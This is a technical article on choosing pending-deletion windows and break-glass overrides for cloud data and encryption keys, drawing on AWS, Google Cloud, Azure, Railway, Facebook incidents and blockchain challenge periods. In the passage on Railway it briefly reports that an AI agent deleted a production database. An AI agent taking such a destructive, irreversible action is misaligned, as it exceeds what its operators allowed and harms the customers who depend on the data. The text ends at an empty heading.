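# Choosing delay lengths and designing break-glass overrides for destructive operations

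## How a delayed deletion works

When someone requests a delayed deletion, the system marks the file, database, encryption key or account for removal, usually blocks its use at once, and destroys it only after a set period. Until then, anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. Large cloud services set the period anywhere from a day to four months.

Services delay deletion because people delete the wrong thing by accident and intruders delete things on purpose. In *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, Noer and Roth (2024) compare Google's soft delete with the recycle bin on a personal computer, except that one accident in a company can remove millions or even billions of stored objects. The owner of a recycle bin can also empty it at any time, whereas some cloud services let nobody permanently remove deleted data before the delay ends.

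The *pending-deletion window* is the time between the deletion request and irreversible destruction. To *cancel* is to stop the deletion during that window and keep the resource. Resources are usually *soft-deleted* during the window, meaning that ordinary users and programs cannot access the data but it can still be recovered. The *purge* is the final step, after which nobody can recover the data or key.

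### One key, from request to purge

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a Key Management Service that holds encryption keys for its customers. The customers' disks, backups and files are stored as ciphertext, which can't be read without the right key, so destroying a key makes every copy of the data it protects permanently unreadable. AWS warns that the service does not store ciphertexts or keep count of them, so an administrator about to delete a key cannot look up how much data depends on it.

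In the procedure described in AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, the administrator selects the key on a screen that shows when each key was last used, enters a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, and ticks a box to confirm. A program can make the same request with a single command, and the waiting period defaults to 30 days if the command doesn't specify one. AWS began tracking last use only on 23 April 2026 in most regions, so a key with no last-used date may still have been used before then.

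The key's state changes at once to "pending deletion", every request to encrypt or decrypt with it fails, and AWS writes an entry in the customer's activity log. AWS deletes nothing until the wait ends. The customer can set an alarm that goes off if any person or program tries to use the key during the wait, since such an attempt means something still needs it.

The wait can last up to 24 hours longer than the chosen number of days. In the example in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, a request for a seven-day wait made at 00:33 GMT on 10 December 2016 returns a deletion date of midnight at the start of 18 December, nearly eight days later.

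If an administrator cancels the deletion in time, the key comes back disabled, and the administrator must enable it separately before anything can use it, according to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*. Cancelling prevents the permanent loss, but any outage the deletion request caused continues until someone enables the key.

AWS has no command for moving a key's deletion date earlier. According to AWS's table of key states, an administrator can cancel a pending deletion but can't enable the key, disable it or schedule its deletion again while it is pending. An administrator who chose 30 days and wants a shorter wait must cancel the deletion, schedule it again, and wait at least seven days from the new request.

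When the window closes, AWS deletes the key and its metadata and logs the event. Everything encrypted under the key becomes permanently unreadable, with narrow exceptions. The customer can recreate a deleted replica of a multi-region key from the primary copy in another region. The customer can also rebuild a message-authentication key, or a key pair for public-key encryption or signatures, if it was made elsewhere and they kept the original. Keeping the original doesn't help with an ordinary symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, because AWS binds each ciphertext to metadata unique to the destroyed key.

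### What "deleted" can mean

People say "deleted" for three events that may happen months apart: the customer loses access, the customer can no longer cancel the deletion, and the last physical copy disappears.

A deletion request normally cuts off access immediately, but the effects can appear later. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes an encrypted disk attached to a running virtual server. The server's hardware holds a working copy of the disk's data key, so the disk keeps reading and writing after someone schedules the master key for deletion. The failure appears only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. AWS notes that a production disk can run for months or years without a single call to its master key. The AWS waiting period lasts about a month at most, so the master key can be purged before anything visibly breaks. People who hold the public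 half of a key pair can also keep encrypting messages that nobody will be able to read, and no alarm inside AWS can detect this.

A deletion can be cancelled until the purge, but a container and its contents may be purged on different dates. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects. An owner can restore a project for 30 days after shutting it down, but Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* warns that files in its storage service may be deleted after seven. A project restored on day 20 may therefore come back without those files. It also comes back with no billing account attached, and some of its services can take up to 36 hours to work fully again.

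Physically destroying the data takes longest. According to a Google Cloud description last updated in May 2024, a recovery period of up to 30 days may follow the deletion request. Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request, long enough for two rounds of the periodic clean-up that overwrites discarded data. Backups made before the deletion expire within six months of the request.

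According to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*, encryption key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction time. That is up to 75 days after the request with the default 30-day window, and up to 165 days with the longest window, 120 days. Both totals are within the 180 days that Google promises for deleting customer data in general. The customer cannot recover the key once the window has closed, even while copies remain. On AWS, customers who keep keys in a dedicated hardware cluster have to deal with remaining copies themselves, because AWS does not remove key material from the cluster's backups. A cluster rebuilt from one of those backups may contain the deleted key.

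Destroying a key can also serve as a way to delete data. This technique, called cryptographic erasure, makes every remaining copy of the data unreadable, including those in backups. Google uses it in its storage service to complete a deletion before the disks' old contents have all been overwritten. If someone purges a key by mistake, the customer therefore can't recover the data from backups, as they could after other mistakes.

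Users who see only "deleted" can't tell whether the data has been purged or is only scheduled for purging. A customer of Railway, which hosts applications and databases, tried five times to delete a storage volume (a kind of virtual disk). Each time the software reported success, but the volume stayed in the list. The deletion was already queued, with the purge due after 48 hours. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the customer, meirelon, suggested a message that mentioned the 48-hour wait, which would have made the repeated attempts unnecessary.

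### Changing the clock

To *shorten* a window is to move the purge earlier, even to the present moment. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, allows this for the vaults where customers store keys and passwords. Deleting a key and purging it are separate operations that require separate permissions. A user with both permissions can delete a key and purge it moments later, even if the window is nominally 90 days.

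Customers can block early purges by turning on purge protection, which is off by default. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* calls the result "a recycle bin with a time based lock". Neither administrators nor Microsoft can override the lock or turn it off, so even a customer with a good reason to purge early must wait.

Two designs fall between an open purge command and an absolute lock. An *expedited path* is a faster route, with its own checks, planned in advance for a known class of requests. For instance, a company might purge test accounts after one day instead of thirty, once a program has confirmed that they hold no customer data. A *break-glass override*, named after the alarm behind a glass pane, is an exceptional, logged power to skip or shorten a safeguard in an emergency. Designers know in advance which requests will use an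 expedited path, so they can write checks to suit them. They know much less about which requests will need an override, so they have to rely more on who may use it and on what happens afterwards.

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, have a similar delay called a *timelock*. Blockchain software enforces a wait between the approval of a change, such as a transfer of funds or new program code, and its execution. As with a delayed deletion, the wait gives people a chance to notice a bad decision before it takes effect.

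### Windows in current services

Railway used to apply its 48-hour deletion window only to volumes deleted on its website. A request through its programming interface destroyed a volume immediately, as one customer found in April 2026 after deleting the wrong one of two volumes (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions by either route now wait. Railway made the change after an AI agent, a language-model program that carries out tasks by calling tools such as command lines and cloud interfaces, deleted a production database. When another customer asked for help removing a volume, Railway's support bot replied that the window "cannot be shortened" and that staff could not speed it up (alfer-svg, 2026, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*).

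Google Cloud's storage service is among the most permissive. It keeps deleted files for seven days by default, but customers can set a different period or none at all. Google Cloud's *Key version states* describes a much wider range of delays for keys, but customers must choose one when they create the key.

| Resource | Minimum | Default | Maximum | Can the customer turn the wait off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
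| AWS encryption keys | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | No |
| Google Cloud Storage files and buckets | 7 days | 7 days | 90 days | Yes, by setting the period to 0 |
| Google Cloud projects | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | No setting documented; some contents may go after 7 days |
| Google Cloud encryption keys | 24 hours | 30 days | 120 days | No, except for import-only keys, which may have a wait of 0 |
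| Microsoft Azure keys | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days | Not once soft deletion is on, but a privileged user can purge at once unless purge protection is on |
| Railway volumes that hold data | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | No |

When the length of the delay is set matters if an intruder has taken over an administrator's account. On AWS, the person who requests the deletion picks the wait, so an intruder can pick seven days unless the customer has written a rule requiring a longer wait. For Google and Azure keys, the customer sets the wait when creating the key or its vault, and nobody can change it later. In Google's storage service, an administrator can change the period at any time, but the change applies only to files deleted afterwards. An intruder can therefore set the period to 0 and then delete files with no recovery window.

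### The choices behind a window

How long to wait depends first on *detection latency*, the time from a mistaken or hostile deletion until someone notices it, and *response latency*, the time from then until someone has cancelled the deletion or secured the data. If the delay is shorter than the two combined, the data will be deleted before anyone can save it. A longer delay increases the *holding cost*, which is the storage, fees, blocked names, exposure or legal risk that each extra day adds.

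The designer must also decide which operations to delay. Delaying the delete command protects little if an *equivalent operation*, a different one that causes the same loss, takes effect immediately.

A leaked key needs to stop working immediately, but it can be destroyed later. A *freeze*, a reversible emergency stop that blocks use or change, may be enough. If a break-glass override exists, its *override rate*, the share of all operations that go through it, gives some idea of whether people still treat it as exceptional.

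AWS's *Control access to key deletion* lists scheduling and cancelling a deletion as separate permissions, although key administrators typically hold both. A customer can therefore let many people cancel a deletion but only a few schedule one, or let an AI agent cancel deletions but not schedule them.

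## How long mistakes go unnoticed, and how long recovery takes

A pending-deletion window is useful only if people can get through four steps before it closes. Someone has to notice the mistake, reach a person with the authority to act, decide that the deletion really was wrong, and then cancel it or restore the data. Noticing is the detection latency, and the other three steps make up the response latency. The shortest useful window is therefore:

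time to notice + time to reach someone + time to decide + time to cancel or restore

In 2012, Google took about a month to notice that it had deleted Google Music customers' audio files by mistake, and about another week to restore most of them. According to *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services, Google first ran a redesigned program for removing user-deleted tracks on 6 February. The program also removed tracks that nobody had deleted. A user complained about skipped tracks on 6 March. The complaint looked like a streaming fault until an engineer traced it to the deletion program on 7 March. On 8 March the team learned that about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users were missing, and requested the backup tapes that afternoon. By 13 March users could play the 436,223 tracks that were on the tapes. Google replaced most of the others from its music store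 and instructed users' devices to upload the rest again.

Detection took 29 days and the response took seven. Google had expected the tape recovery to take two days, but it took five. The storage contractor left out 1,862 tapes, and an unrelated failure occupied the music team for two days. The team was also under pressure to restart the faulty program, because pausing it held up deletions that other users had requested. A 30-day window on the tracks removed on 6 February would have closed on 7 March, before anyone knew which tracks to save.

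### When recovery must finish before the purge

An administrator can cancel the deletion of an encryption key with one command at any time before the purge. Restoring files in Google's storage service takes longer, because the service copies each deleted file back into place, and the deleted originals keep expiring on schedule during the copying. Google Cloud's *Soft Delete* therefore tells customers to start early enough to finish within the retention period.

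Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a restore speed of about 10 million objects an hour. At that speed, restoring a billion objects takes 100 hours, or a little over four days. If someone deletes a billion objects at once under the default seven-day window, the customer has less than three days to notice, find the right person and decide whether to restore them. Even if the restore starts immediately, the customer can recover at most about 1.7 billion objects within a seven-day window, or 480 million within a two-day window.

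Google Cloud advises a longer window for very large collections of files. Customers have to choose it in advance because a new setting doesn't affect files already deleted.

### How long mistakes take to surface

According to Google, people report or detect most account hijackings and data-integrity problems within 60 days. Google's chapter lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays and concludes that the case for waiting longer than 60 "may not be strong". But "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and Google gives no breakdown by day, so we can't tell how many more cases a 60-day delay would save than a 30-day one.

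Google also studied 19 of its own data recoveries. Users most often lost data because a software bug deleted it or broke the links between records. In the hardest cases, bugs deleted or corrupted a little data at a time, and engineers didn't find them until weeks to months after releasing the faulty software. The 60-day rule probably works better for hijackings and sudden deletions than for these bugs.

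Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues (2020) describe DELF, the system that carries out deletions on Facebook and Instagram. As DELF deletes a user's post or account, it writes an encrypted copy of the removed records, including the links between them, to a restoration log. Engineers can run the log in reverse to restore everything. After 90 days, the system discards the key to each entry, making it unreadable. Facebook also keeps its ordinary backups for 90 days.

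The authors examined 21 incidents between February and December 2019 in which engineers used these logs to recover wrongly deleted data. In April a developer ran a clean-up job to remove invalid records of users' devices. Because of a bug, the job deleted a whole batch whenever one record in it was invalid, and it removed about 100 million records. The loss interfered with logging in, and automatic alerts reached the team the same day. Two engineers restored the records in 12 hours.

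An Instagram error in October took longer to find. Developers had linked each discussion thread to the photo posted in it, so that deleting the thread also deleted the photo. They then reused that type of link for sharing, which meant that anyone who shared another person's photo in a new thread could delete the original by deleting the thread. Users removed about 17,000 photos this way, some with tens of millions of likes and comments. Complaints revealed the bug within 10 days, and the restoration took about 10 more. A seven-day window would have expired for the earliest photos before anyone knew about the bug.

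Cohn-Gordon and colleagues report significant data loss in only one incident during this period. A program had been sending DELF requests to delete the wrong videos, and nobody noticed for two years, until users complained. By then most of the logs that could have helped had long expired.

An earlier bug shows how slow recovery can be without such logs. In 2018, Facebook's software let a temporary post and a permanent one share the same video, and deleted the video when the temporary post expired. Engineers found the bug 100 days after its release, by investigating user complaints. It had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. Each video consisted of dozens of separate records and files, and once these were deleted, there was no record of which ones belonged together. More than ten engineering teams spent 70 days rebuilding videos from backups, but could not recover them all because the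 bug had run for longer than Facebook kept backups.

Restoring a video is harder than restoring a device record, but much of the difference between 70 days and 12 hours came from preparation. Even with good logs, a late restoration can conflict with changes made since the deletion. For instance, DELF will not restore a deleted account if another user has since claimed its phone number.

### Errors that delete a little every day

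If someone deletes a million files in one minute, every file has the same deadline, and a rescuer who beats it can save them all. Slow errors are different because the oldest deletions expire while the bug is still running. Suppose a bug deletes items at a steady rate for *T* days before anyone notices, and each item stays recoverable for *L* days. On the day of discovery only the last *L* days' deletions are still recoverable. If *T* is greater than *L*, the share already lost is:

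(*T* − *L*) / *T*

For an error that runs for 100 days, a 90-day window loses 10% of the items and a 30-day window loses 70%. The table applies the formula to the detection times in the Facebook incidents.

| Time before discovery | 2-day window | 7-day window | 30-day window | 60-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (device records) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 days (Instagram photos) | 80% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
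| 100 days (2018 videos) | 98% | 93% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 years (wrong videos) | over 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 88% |

The figures in the table are illustrations, since Cohn-Gordon and colleagues do not report how fast each bug deleted data or what share Facebook lost in the end. On a growing service, more of the deletions would be recent, so the losses would be smaller than in the table. The losses would be larger if a bug did most of its damage in its first week.

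The table also omits items that expire during the repair, after the error is discovered. With a 100-day error, a 90-day window and a 70-day recovery, roughly the figures for the 2018 bug, the loss grows from 10% to 80% if the engineers can't save anything until the last day of the recovery. If they can restore items steadily from the start, beginning with the oldest deletions, they lose nothing more, because they restore 90 days' worth of deletions in 70 days and stay ahead of the purge. If they begin with the newest, they lose another 39% of the items. Where the system allows it, engineers should pause the purge before they restore anything.

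Once an error has outlasted the window, finding it a day sooner saves as many items as making the window a day longer. With a 30-day window, finding the 100-day error on day 50 cuts the permanent loss from 70 days' worth of items to 20. Extending the window to 80 days instead would cut the loss by the same amount, but the engineers would have to restore 80 days' worth of items rather than 30, and the company would have to store every deleted item for 50 more days.

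### What shortens detection

The easiest way to help people notice a mistaken deletion is to cut off access to the data as soon as someone requests the deletion. Whatever depends on the data then fails while the data can still be recovered. The loss of Facebook's device records, for example, disrupted logins and set off alerts within a day. If a system left data in normal use until the purge, most people would learn of the mistake only once it was permanent.

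A failure reveals a mistake only if someone tries to use the missing data and realises why the attempt failed. Google Music's users could have noticed missing tracks at any time in February, but a month passed before a complaint led to an investigation.

Engineers can also search for damage themselves. Gmail runs programs called validators that check daily whether its stored data are consistent. Google reports that within 24 hours they expose bugs that make the data inconsistent. Google Drive has a validator that compares the contents of files with the folders that list them. In 2013 it found and repaired a mismatch that could otherwise have become an emergency.

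The validators that run these checks use a significant part of Gmail's computing capacity. The largest has so much to check that Google splits the work into 10 to 14 parts and runs one a day, so a fault can go unnoticed for up to two weeks. Strict checks also fail on harmless changes, and engineers eventually abandon them. Google recommends checking only for faults that would be devastating to users.

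A validator checks for contradictions, so it can miss a deletion that leaves the remaining records consistent. DELF also checks for bad deletion rules. For example, if photos of a certain kind usually existed before the threads that link to them, deleting a thread probably shouldn't delete its photo. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues tried a set of these checks on links that developers had already labelled. The checks flagged 89.5% of the links that should not pass a deletion on, and 93% of the links they flagged were correct. They can't help when a program requests the deletion of the wrong object, as happened in the two-year incident.

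Alerts on the number of deletions work best for sudden accidents. According to Google, engineers often avoid them because the rate for any one user varies so much. Google suggests monitoring the total across all users and setting a very high threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile. This could catch a runaway clean-up job but would probably miss a bug that adds 1% to the daily total. Deletion windows are also least effective against such slow bugs.

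Users or their complaints revealed four of the five errors described here: the missing music, the Instagram photos and both sets of Facebook videos. This is a good reason to tell owners when something of theirs is due for deletion. A useful notice names the item, the person or program that requested the deletion, and the purge date. A copy should go to an address the requester can't change, because an intruder who controls the account can delete the notice as well. The notices also have to be rare enough that people read them, which may be difficult when an AI agent makes hundreds of deletions a day.

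Records of last use can prevent a bad request by showing an administrator that something still needs the key or file. But the records must cover a long enough period, and AWS's are still too short to show the use of a key that a company needs only every March.

### Yearly jobs, holidays and patient intruders

An annual tax calculation or audit can depend on data that nothing else uses. If someone deletes that data the day after the job runs, almost a year may pass before anything fails, but the longest waiting period Google allows for an encryption key is 120 days. Making every waiting period a year long would rarely be worthwhile. An administrator who knows about the job can run it by hand during the waiting period, after the system has blocked access to the data, and see whether it fails.

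Weekends and holidays mostly lengthen the time people take to respond. A 48-hour window that opens at 6 p.m. on Friday closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, perhaps before anyone has read the alert. A seven-day window that opens on 24 December may contain only two or three working days. A team without someone on call at all hours should set the window to the longest stretch when nobody who can cancel a deletion is at work, plus the time needed to investigate and restore.

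Intruders can deliberately choose a bad moment for the victim. Dwell time is how long an intruder has been inside a network before the victim finds out. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers gained access under false pretences. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program for getting back into a network, lasted 393 days on average.

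Dwell time measures the length of the whole intrusion, not how long a deletion goes unnoticed. An intruder may spend four months reading email and then delete everything in an afternoon, which the victim will notice immediately. It is more dangerous when an intruder deletes something that nobody looks at from day to day, such as backups. Ransomware gangs now try to make recovery impossible before they demand payment, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that some delete backup files from cloud storage.

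In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Such attackers could delete the backups and wait for the delay window to close before demanding money. A seven-day window would require them to stay hidden for another week, but half of all intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted two weeks or more. A longer window makes this riskier for them, but an alert when someone deletes a backup helps more, because it doesn't depend on anyone needing the backup.

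Responding to an attack can also take longer than responding to an accident. Mandiant describes attackers who locked defenders out of their own emergency accounts. The victim then has to regain control before cancelling any pending operation, while the delay continues to run down.

### Why incident records understate slow cases

The 21 Facebook incidents make 90 days look safer than it probably is. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues selected cases in which engineers had used the restoration logs, so the sample excludes errors that nobody noticed and errors found too late to attempt a recovery. Google's 60-day figure has a similar weakness, because it covers only problems that someone reported or detected. A person who misses a photo after three years may assume they deleted it themselves and not report it.

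Evidence also disappears while a mistake goes unnoticed. Organisations commonly keep activity logs for 90 days, and Mandiant warns that if an intrusion lasts a year, this leaves them unable to find out how the attackers got in. Similarly, investigators who discover an old deletion may be unable to tell when it happened or what caused it.

Public statements can hide the size of a loss. Videomaker's *Facebook glitch abruptly deleted a number of creators’ Live videos* reported in 2018 that Facebook would not say how many videos the bug had deleted, only that it affected a small minority of all Live videos. Two years later, Facebook's engineers put the number at hundreds of millions. Both statements may be true, but someone compiling incidents from news reports would have recorded this one as minor.

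The missing cases probably do less harm than their number suggests, since losing a file that nobody looks for again matters little. But some data become important years later, such as records a company needs for a lawsuit. Published detection times are therefore better read as a minimum than as a typical range.

### Seven days or five: a window built from its parts

Blockchain developers have publicly worked out, step by step, how long one such window should be. Ethereum is a blockchain maintained by many independent computers called validators. To save money, services called rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum. An optimistic rollup treats its results as correct unless someone proves them false during a challenge period, traditionally seven days. If a false result survives that long, a thief can use it to withdraw other people's money. Challenging a result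 therefore serves the same purpose as cancelling a deletion.

In *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, L2BEAT, a group that rates the safety of rollups, argues that the seven days allow time to respond to an attack in which a majority of validators keep honest challenges off the blockchain. L2BEAT assigns 24 hours to detecting the censorship. Ethereum's developers and users then have five days to agree on, write and switch on a new version of the software that penalises the attackers. The last day is for completing the challenge. L2BEAT rejects the common assumption that the seven days are for the moves in a challenge, which can number about 70.

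The five days are the least certain part. Ethereum's developers once finished an emergency upgrade in six days, but someone replying to L2BEAT pointed out that the change made after the 2016 theft from a fund called the DAO took nearly a month. Detection could also be harder than the plan assumes. The honest side may have to make 35 moves, and attackers who delay each one by about five hours can use up all seven days without blocking any transaction for long. The plan works only if people can recognise such intermittent censorship within a day.

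L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, published on 30 April 2026, lowered the minimum to five days for rollups at Stage 1, the middle of its three safety ratings. These rollups already rely on a council that can change their software immediately. L2BEAT judged it inconsistent to accept that risk while still requiring protection against a hostile majority of validators, which it considers less likely. Rollups at Stage 2, the highest rating, must still allow seven days.

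Of the five days, one is for overcoming bribery and four are for network failures. To keep a challenge out by bribery, attackers must pay validators at least the challenger's fee for every block, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. Attackers with $100 billion could afford about $14 million a block for one day, so a challenger who offers slightly more should get through. A longer period makes defence cheaper because the attackers have to spread their money over more blocks. L2BEAT's *Cont*, from December 2025, calculates that a defender facing attackers with $10 billion would need about $33 million for a one-hour period, $1.39 million for a day and $200,000 for a week.

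Those calculations assume that the defender needs to get only one transaction through, one that would extend the waiting period to seven days. With this arrangement, most withdrawals could go through after a short wait, and people would have longer to respond when someone raised an alarm. A cloud service could do the same for deletions, with a short window that any authorised person could lengthen after the request, though Google's storage service doesn't offer this.

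For network failures, L2BEAT took the worst disruptions in Ethereum's history, which lasted up to about 12 hours, and multiplied by eight to get four days. The factor of eight is a judgement, but some margin is sensible because a future disruption could be worse than any on record. A reply to the December discussion added that attackers can combine methods, so studying each kind of delay separately isn't enough.

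Arbitrum One, a large rollup, had a period of six days and eight hours instead of the intended seven days, because its developers had calculated it for blocks 13 seconds apart and Ethereum later shortened the interval to 12 seconds. They planned to correct this in an upgrade but never did.

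## Balancing prevented loss against the cost of waiting

The shortest useful window is the time people need to notice and undo a mistake. People catch more mistakes with a longer window, but usually fewer with each extra day. The holding cost keeps adding up, so eventually the cost of another day exceeds the loss it prevents.

A simple model can locate that point. It is an illustration with invented figures, and no cloud service described here is known to use it. It needs four quantities:

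- *q*, the chance that a deletion is a mistake
- *D*, the loss if a mistaken deletion reaches the purge
- *F*(*L*), the chance that someone catches a mistake and cancels the deletion within *L* days
- *c*, the holding cost per day

The expected cost of a window of *L* days is:

*qD*(1 − *F*(*L*)) + *cL*

The first term is the expected loss from mistakes that nobody catches in time, and the second is the cost of waiting. Let *f*(*L*) be the rate at which mistakes surface on day *L* (the density of *F*). One more day of waiting saves about *qD* · *f*(*L*) and costs *c*, so the best window is the one where:

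*qD* · *f*(*L*) = *c*

Suppose that a mistake takes *m* days on average to surface, and that an unnoticed mistake is as likely to surface tomorrow as it was on the first day. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and the best window is:

*L*\* = *m* · ln(*qD* / (*cm*))

If *qD* is no more than *cm*, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best window is zero.

Suppose 1% of a company's database deletions are mistakes, each completed mistake costs $500,000, mistakes take five days on average to surface, and holding a deleted database costs $20 a day. Then *qD* is $5,000, and the best window is 5 × ln 50, or about 20 days.

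| Window | Expected loss | Holding cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 7 days | $1,233 | $140 | $1,373 |
| 20 days | $92 | $400 | $492 |
| 30 days | $12 | $600 | $612 |

With these figures, waiting too long costs less than not waiting long enough. A window 13 days shorter than the best one costs about $880 more, and one 13 days longer costs about $175 more.

The company doesn't need a precise value for *D*, because doubling the loss to $1 million adds only three and a half days to the delay, while doubling the average detection time to ten days adds nearly 13. Finding out how quickly people notice mistakes is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of what a lost database is worth.

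The formula treats cancelling as instant. If cancelling takes a fixed number of days, the window should be that many days longer. Restoring a billion files at Google's published speed takes about four days, so the 20-day window would become 24 days. A three-day window would then cost $60 without preventing any loss.

### How slow mistakes change the answer

Few services will detect mistakes in such a regular pattern. Suppose instead that 90% of mistakes break something and are noticed after two days on average, while the other 10% take 60 days on average to be noticed. The other figures stay the same.

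| Daily holding cost | Best window if all mistakes average 5 days | Best window if 90% average 2 days and 10% average 60 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20 days | 10 days |
| $10 | 23 days | 13 days |
| $5 | 26 days | 31 days |
| $2 | 31 days | 86 days |

In the mixed case, cutting the holding cost from $20 to $2 a day lengthens the best window from 10 days to 86 because of the slow mistakes. These make up a tenth of the total, and one in 60 of them surfaces on the first day, so waiting for them saves at most $5,000 ÷ 600, or $8.33 a day. That is never worth $20 a day, so at that cost the window should close once nearly all the quick mistakes have surfaced. At $2 a day, waiting is worthwhile until the daily saving falls to $2, which takes 86 days.

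The average time for a mistake to surface doesn't show this. In the mixed case, that average is 7.8 days. Putting it into the exponential formula gives a window of 27 days when waiting costs $20 a day, which is far too long, and 45 days when waiting costs $2 a day, which is far too short.

A company therefore needs to know roughly what share of its mistakes surface late, which is hard to learn because incident records tend to omit those mistakes. A long window is the safer guess when holding is cheap. At $2 a day, a 90-day window costs almost exactly the same as the best one, and a 30-day window costs about $70 more.

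### Where the model breaks down

The model covers one deletion at a time, but a faulty program can make thousands of wrong deletions at once. According to Google, the worst sudden data losses come from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing software, especially on batch-processing programs. A company that could absorb a $500,000 loss every few months might not survive a hundred such losses on the same day, even if the average loss per deletion were the same.

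*F* also describes accidents better than attacks, because an intruder can choose the timing and target to suit the window, and may change plans if the window is doubled. Against an attacker, the useful figure is the longest time defenders might need to respond, rather than an average.

Some losses, such as family photographs or the only copy of a patient's history, have no obvious price. The company that chooses the window may also pay the holding cost while its users suffer the loss, so if it counts only its own money, it will choose too short a wait. It can help to run the formula backwards, starting with a window and finding the loss that would justify it. With the figures from the first example, seven days is the best window only if a completed mistake costs about $41,000, and 30 days only if it costs about $4 million. People who can't put a price on a loss may still be able to say that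 it is worse than losing $41,000.

The window may also change how people behave. Noer and Roth suggest that an organisation can prune old data more quickly once it has a way to undo mistakes. The model doesn't include this benefit, and hastier pruning could raise *q*.

### What it costs to store deleted files

Google Cloud charges the same for storing soft-deleted files as live ones, according to *Cloud Storage pricing*. In a June 2026 copy of the page, Standard storage in a single region costs $0.000027397 per gibibyte per hour, or about $0.02 per gigabyte per month. At that price, the $20 a day in the example would pay for storing about 30,000 gigabytes.

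Noer and Roth work out the bill for a customer who stores 1,000,000 gigabytes and deletes 100,000 in a month. A seven-day window costs:

(7 ÷ 30.4375) × 100,000 × $0.02 = $459.96

Here 30.4375 is the average number of days in a month. The customer's ordinary storage bill is $20,000, so the window adds 2.3%. If the customer deletes files at the same rate every month, a 30-day window would add $1,971, or about 10%, and a 90-day window would add $5,914, or about 30%.

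Short-lived files cost far more to protect, relative to their ordinary storage cost. With a seven-day window, a file deleted after an hour incurs charges for 169 hours. A program that writes 100 gigabytes of temporary files every hour and deletes them an hour later has only 100 gigabytes in use at any time, which costs $2 a month. The window adds 16,800 gigabytes awaiting the purge, which costs another $336 a month.

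Overwriting a file has the same effect, because Google's service soft-deletes the old version. Google Cloud advises customers to keep temporary files in separate buckets (its containers for files) with soft deletion turned off, and to rename files with its "move" command. A program that instead copies a file and deletes the original leaves the original in storage until the purge.

Waiting can also be free. Google's cheaper storage classes have minimum billing periods of 30 days for Nearline, 90 for Coldline and 365 for Archive. Google Cloud gives the example of a Nearline file deleted after 23 days. Without soft deletion, the customer would pay an early-deletion charge for the remaining seven days, so a seven-day soft-deletion window keeps the file recoverable at no extra cost.

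A company could also move old files to Archive storage and delete them a year later. Keeping 30,000 gigabytes there for a year costs about $440, before any fees for moving the files, compared with about $400 for 20 days of soft deletion in Standard storage. But the archived files would remain live. Programs could still read them, so nobody would learn that they were still needed, and an intruder could delete them. To prevent this, the company would have to block access itself. Retrieving the files would cost about $1,500.

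Customers who already have backups may not want to pay for another recovery window. Instaclustr, NetApp's managed database service, turned off Google's soft deletion in August 2024. Its backups already let customers recover data for seven days, and it considered another seven unnecessary. In the model, a good backup lowers *D* because a purge no longer destroys the last copy. However, Instaclustr's backups were also files in Google's storage. Its seven-day expiry rule would not protect them from an intruder who deleted them directly, but soft deletion would have.

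Storage prices also change. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reported that NetApp had raised prices on its hard-drive storage by up to 40% from 31 October. A 40% rise in holding cost shortens the 20-day window in the first example by less than two days. In the mixed case, the same rise, from $5 to $7 a day, cuts the best window from 31 days to 16, so a company with many slow mistakes should review its windows when prices change.

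### Two prices for deleted keys

According to its price list, AWS charges $1 a month for an encryption key, but nothing while the key is scheduled for deletion. If the customer cancels the deletion, AWS charges the normal rate for the waiting period. A customer who chooses 30 days rather than seven therefore pays nothing extra, so price is no reason to choose a shorter wait.

By contrast, Microsoft keeps charging the full hourly rate for a Managed HSM after the customer deletes it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. The charges continue because Azure reserves this hardware for each customer and keeps it allocated after deletion. This window lasts 90 days unless the customer chose a shorter one when creating the HSM.

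CostBench's *Azure Key Vault pricing verification* lists the June 2026 price as $3.20 an hour. That is $76.80 a day, $538 for a seven-day window and $6,912 for 90 days.

*Azure Key Vault Managed HSMs still charging* (2025), posted by rku, describes a customer who created two HSMs out of curiosity and deleted them after a couple of days, but the bill kept rising. A Microsoft moderator replied that purge protection was on and nobody could shorten the retention window. The only remedy was to ask the billing department for a refund. At the 2026 price, two HSMs with 90-day windows would cost nearly $14,000 after deletion.

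For a test device that holds nothing of value, the best window is zero. If losing the HSM would cost $500,000 and the other figures match the first example, the best window is about 13 days. At $50 million, it is 36 days, or more than 90 if a tenth of mistakes take 60 days to surface. A 90-day default suits only the last of these customers. Microsoft could serve all of them better by keeping an encrypted copy of the deleted keys and releasing the hardware, if its security design allows that.

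### Blocked names, quotas and exposure

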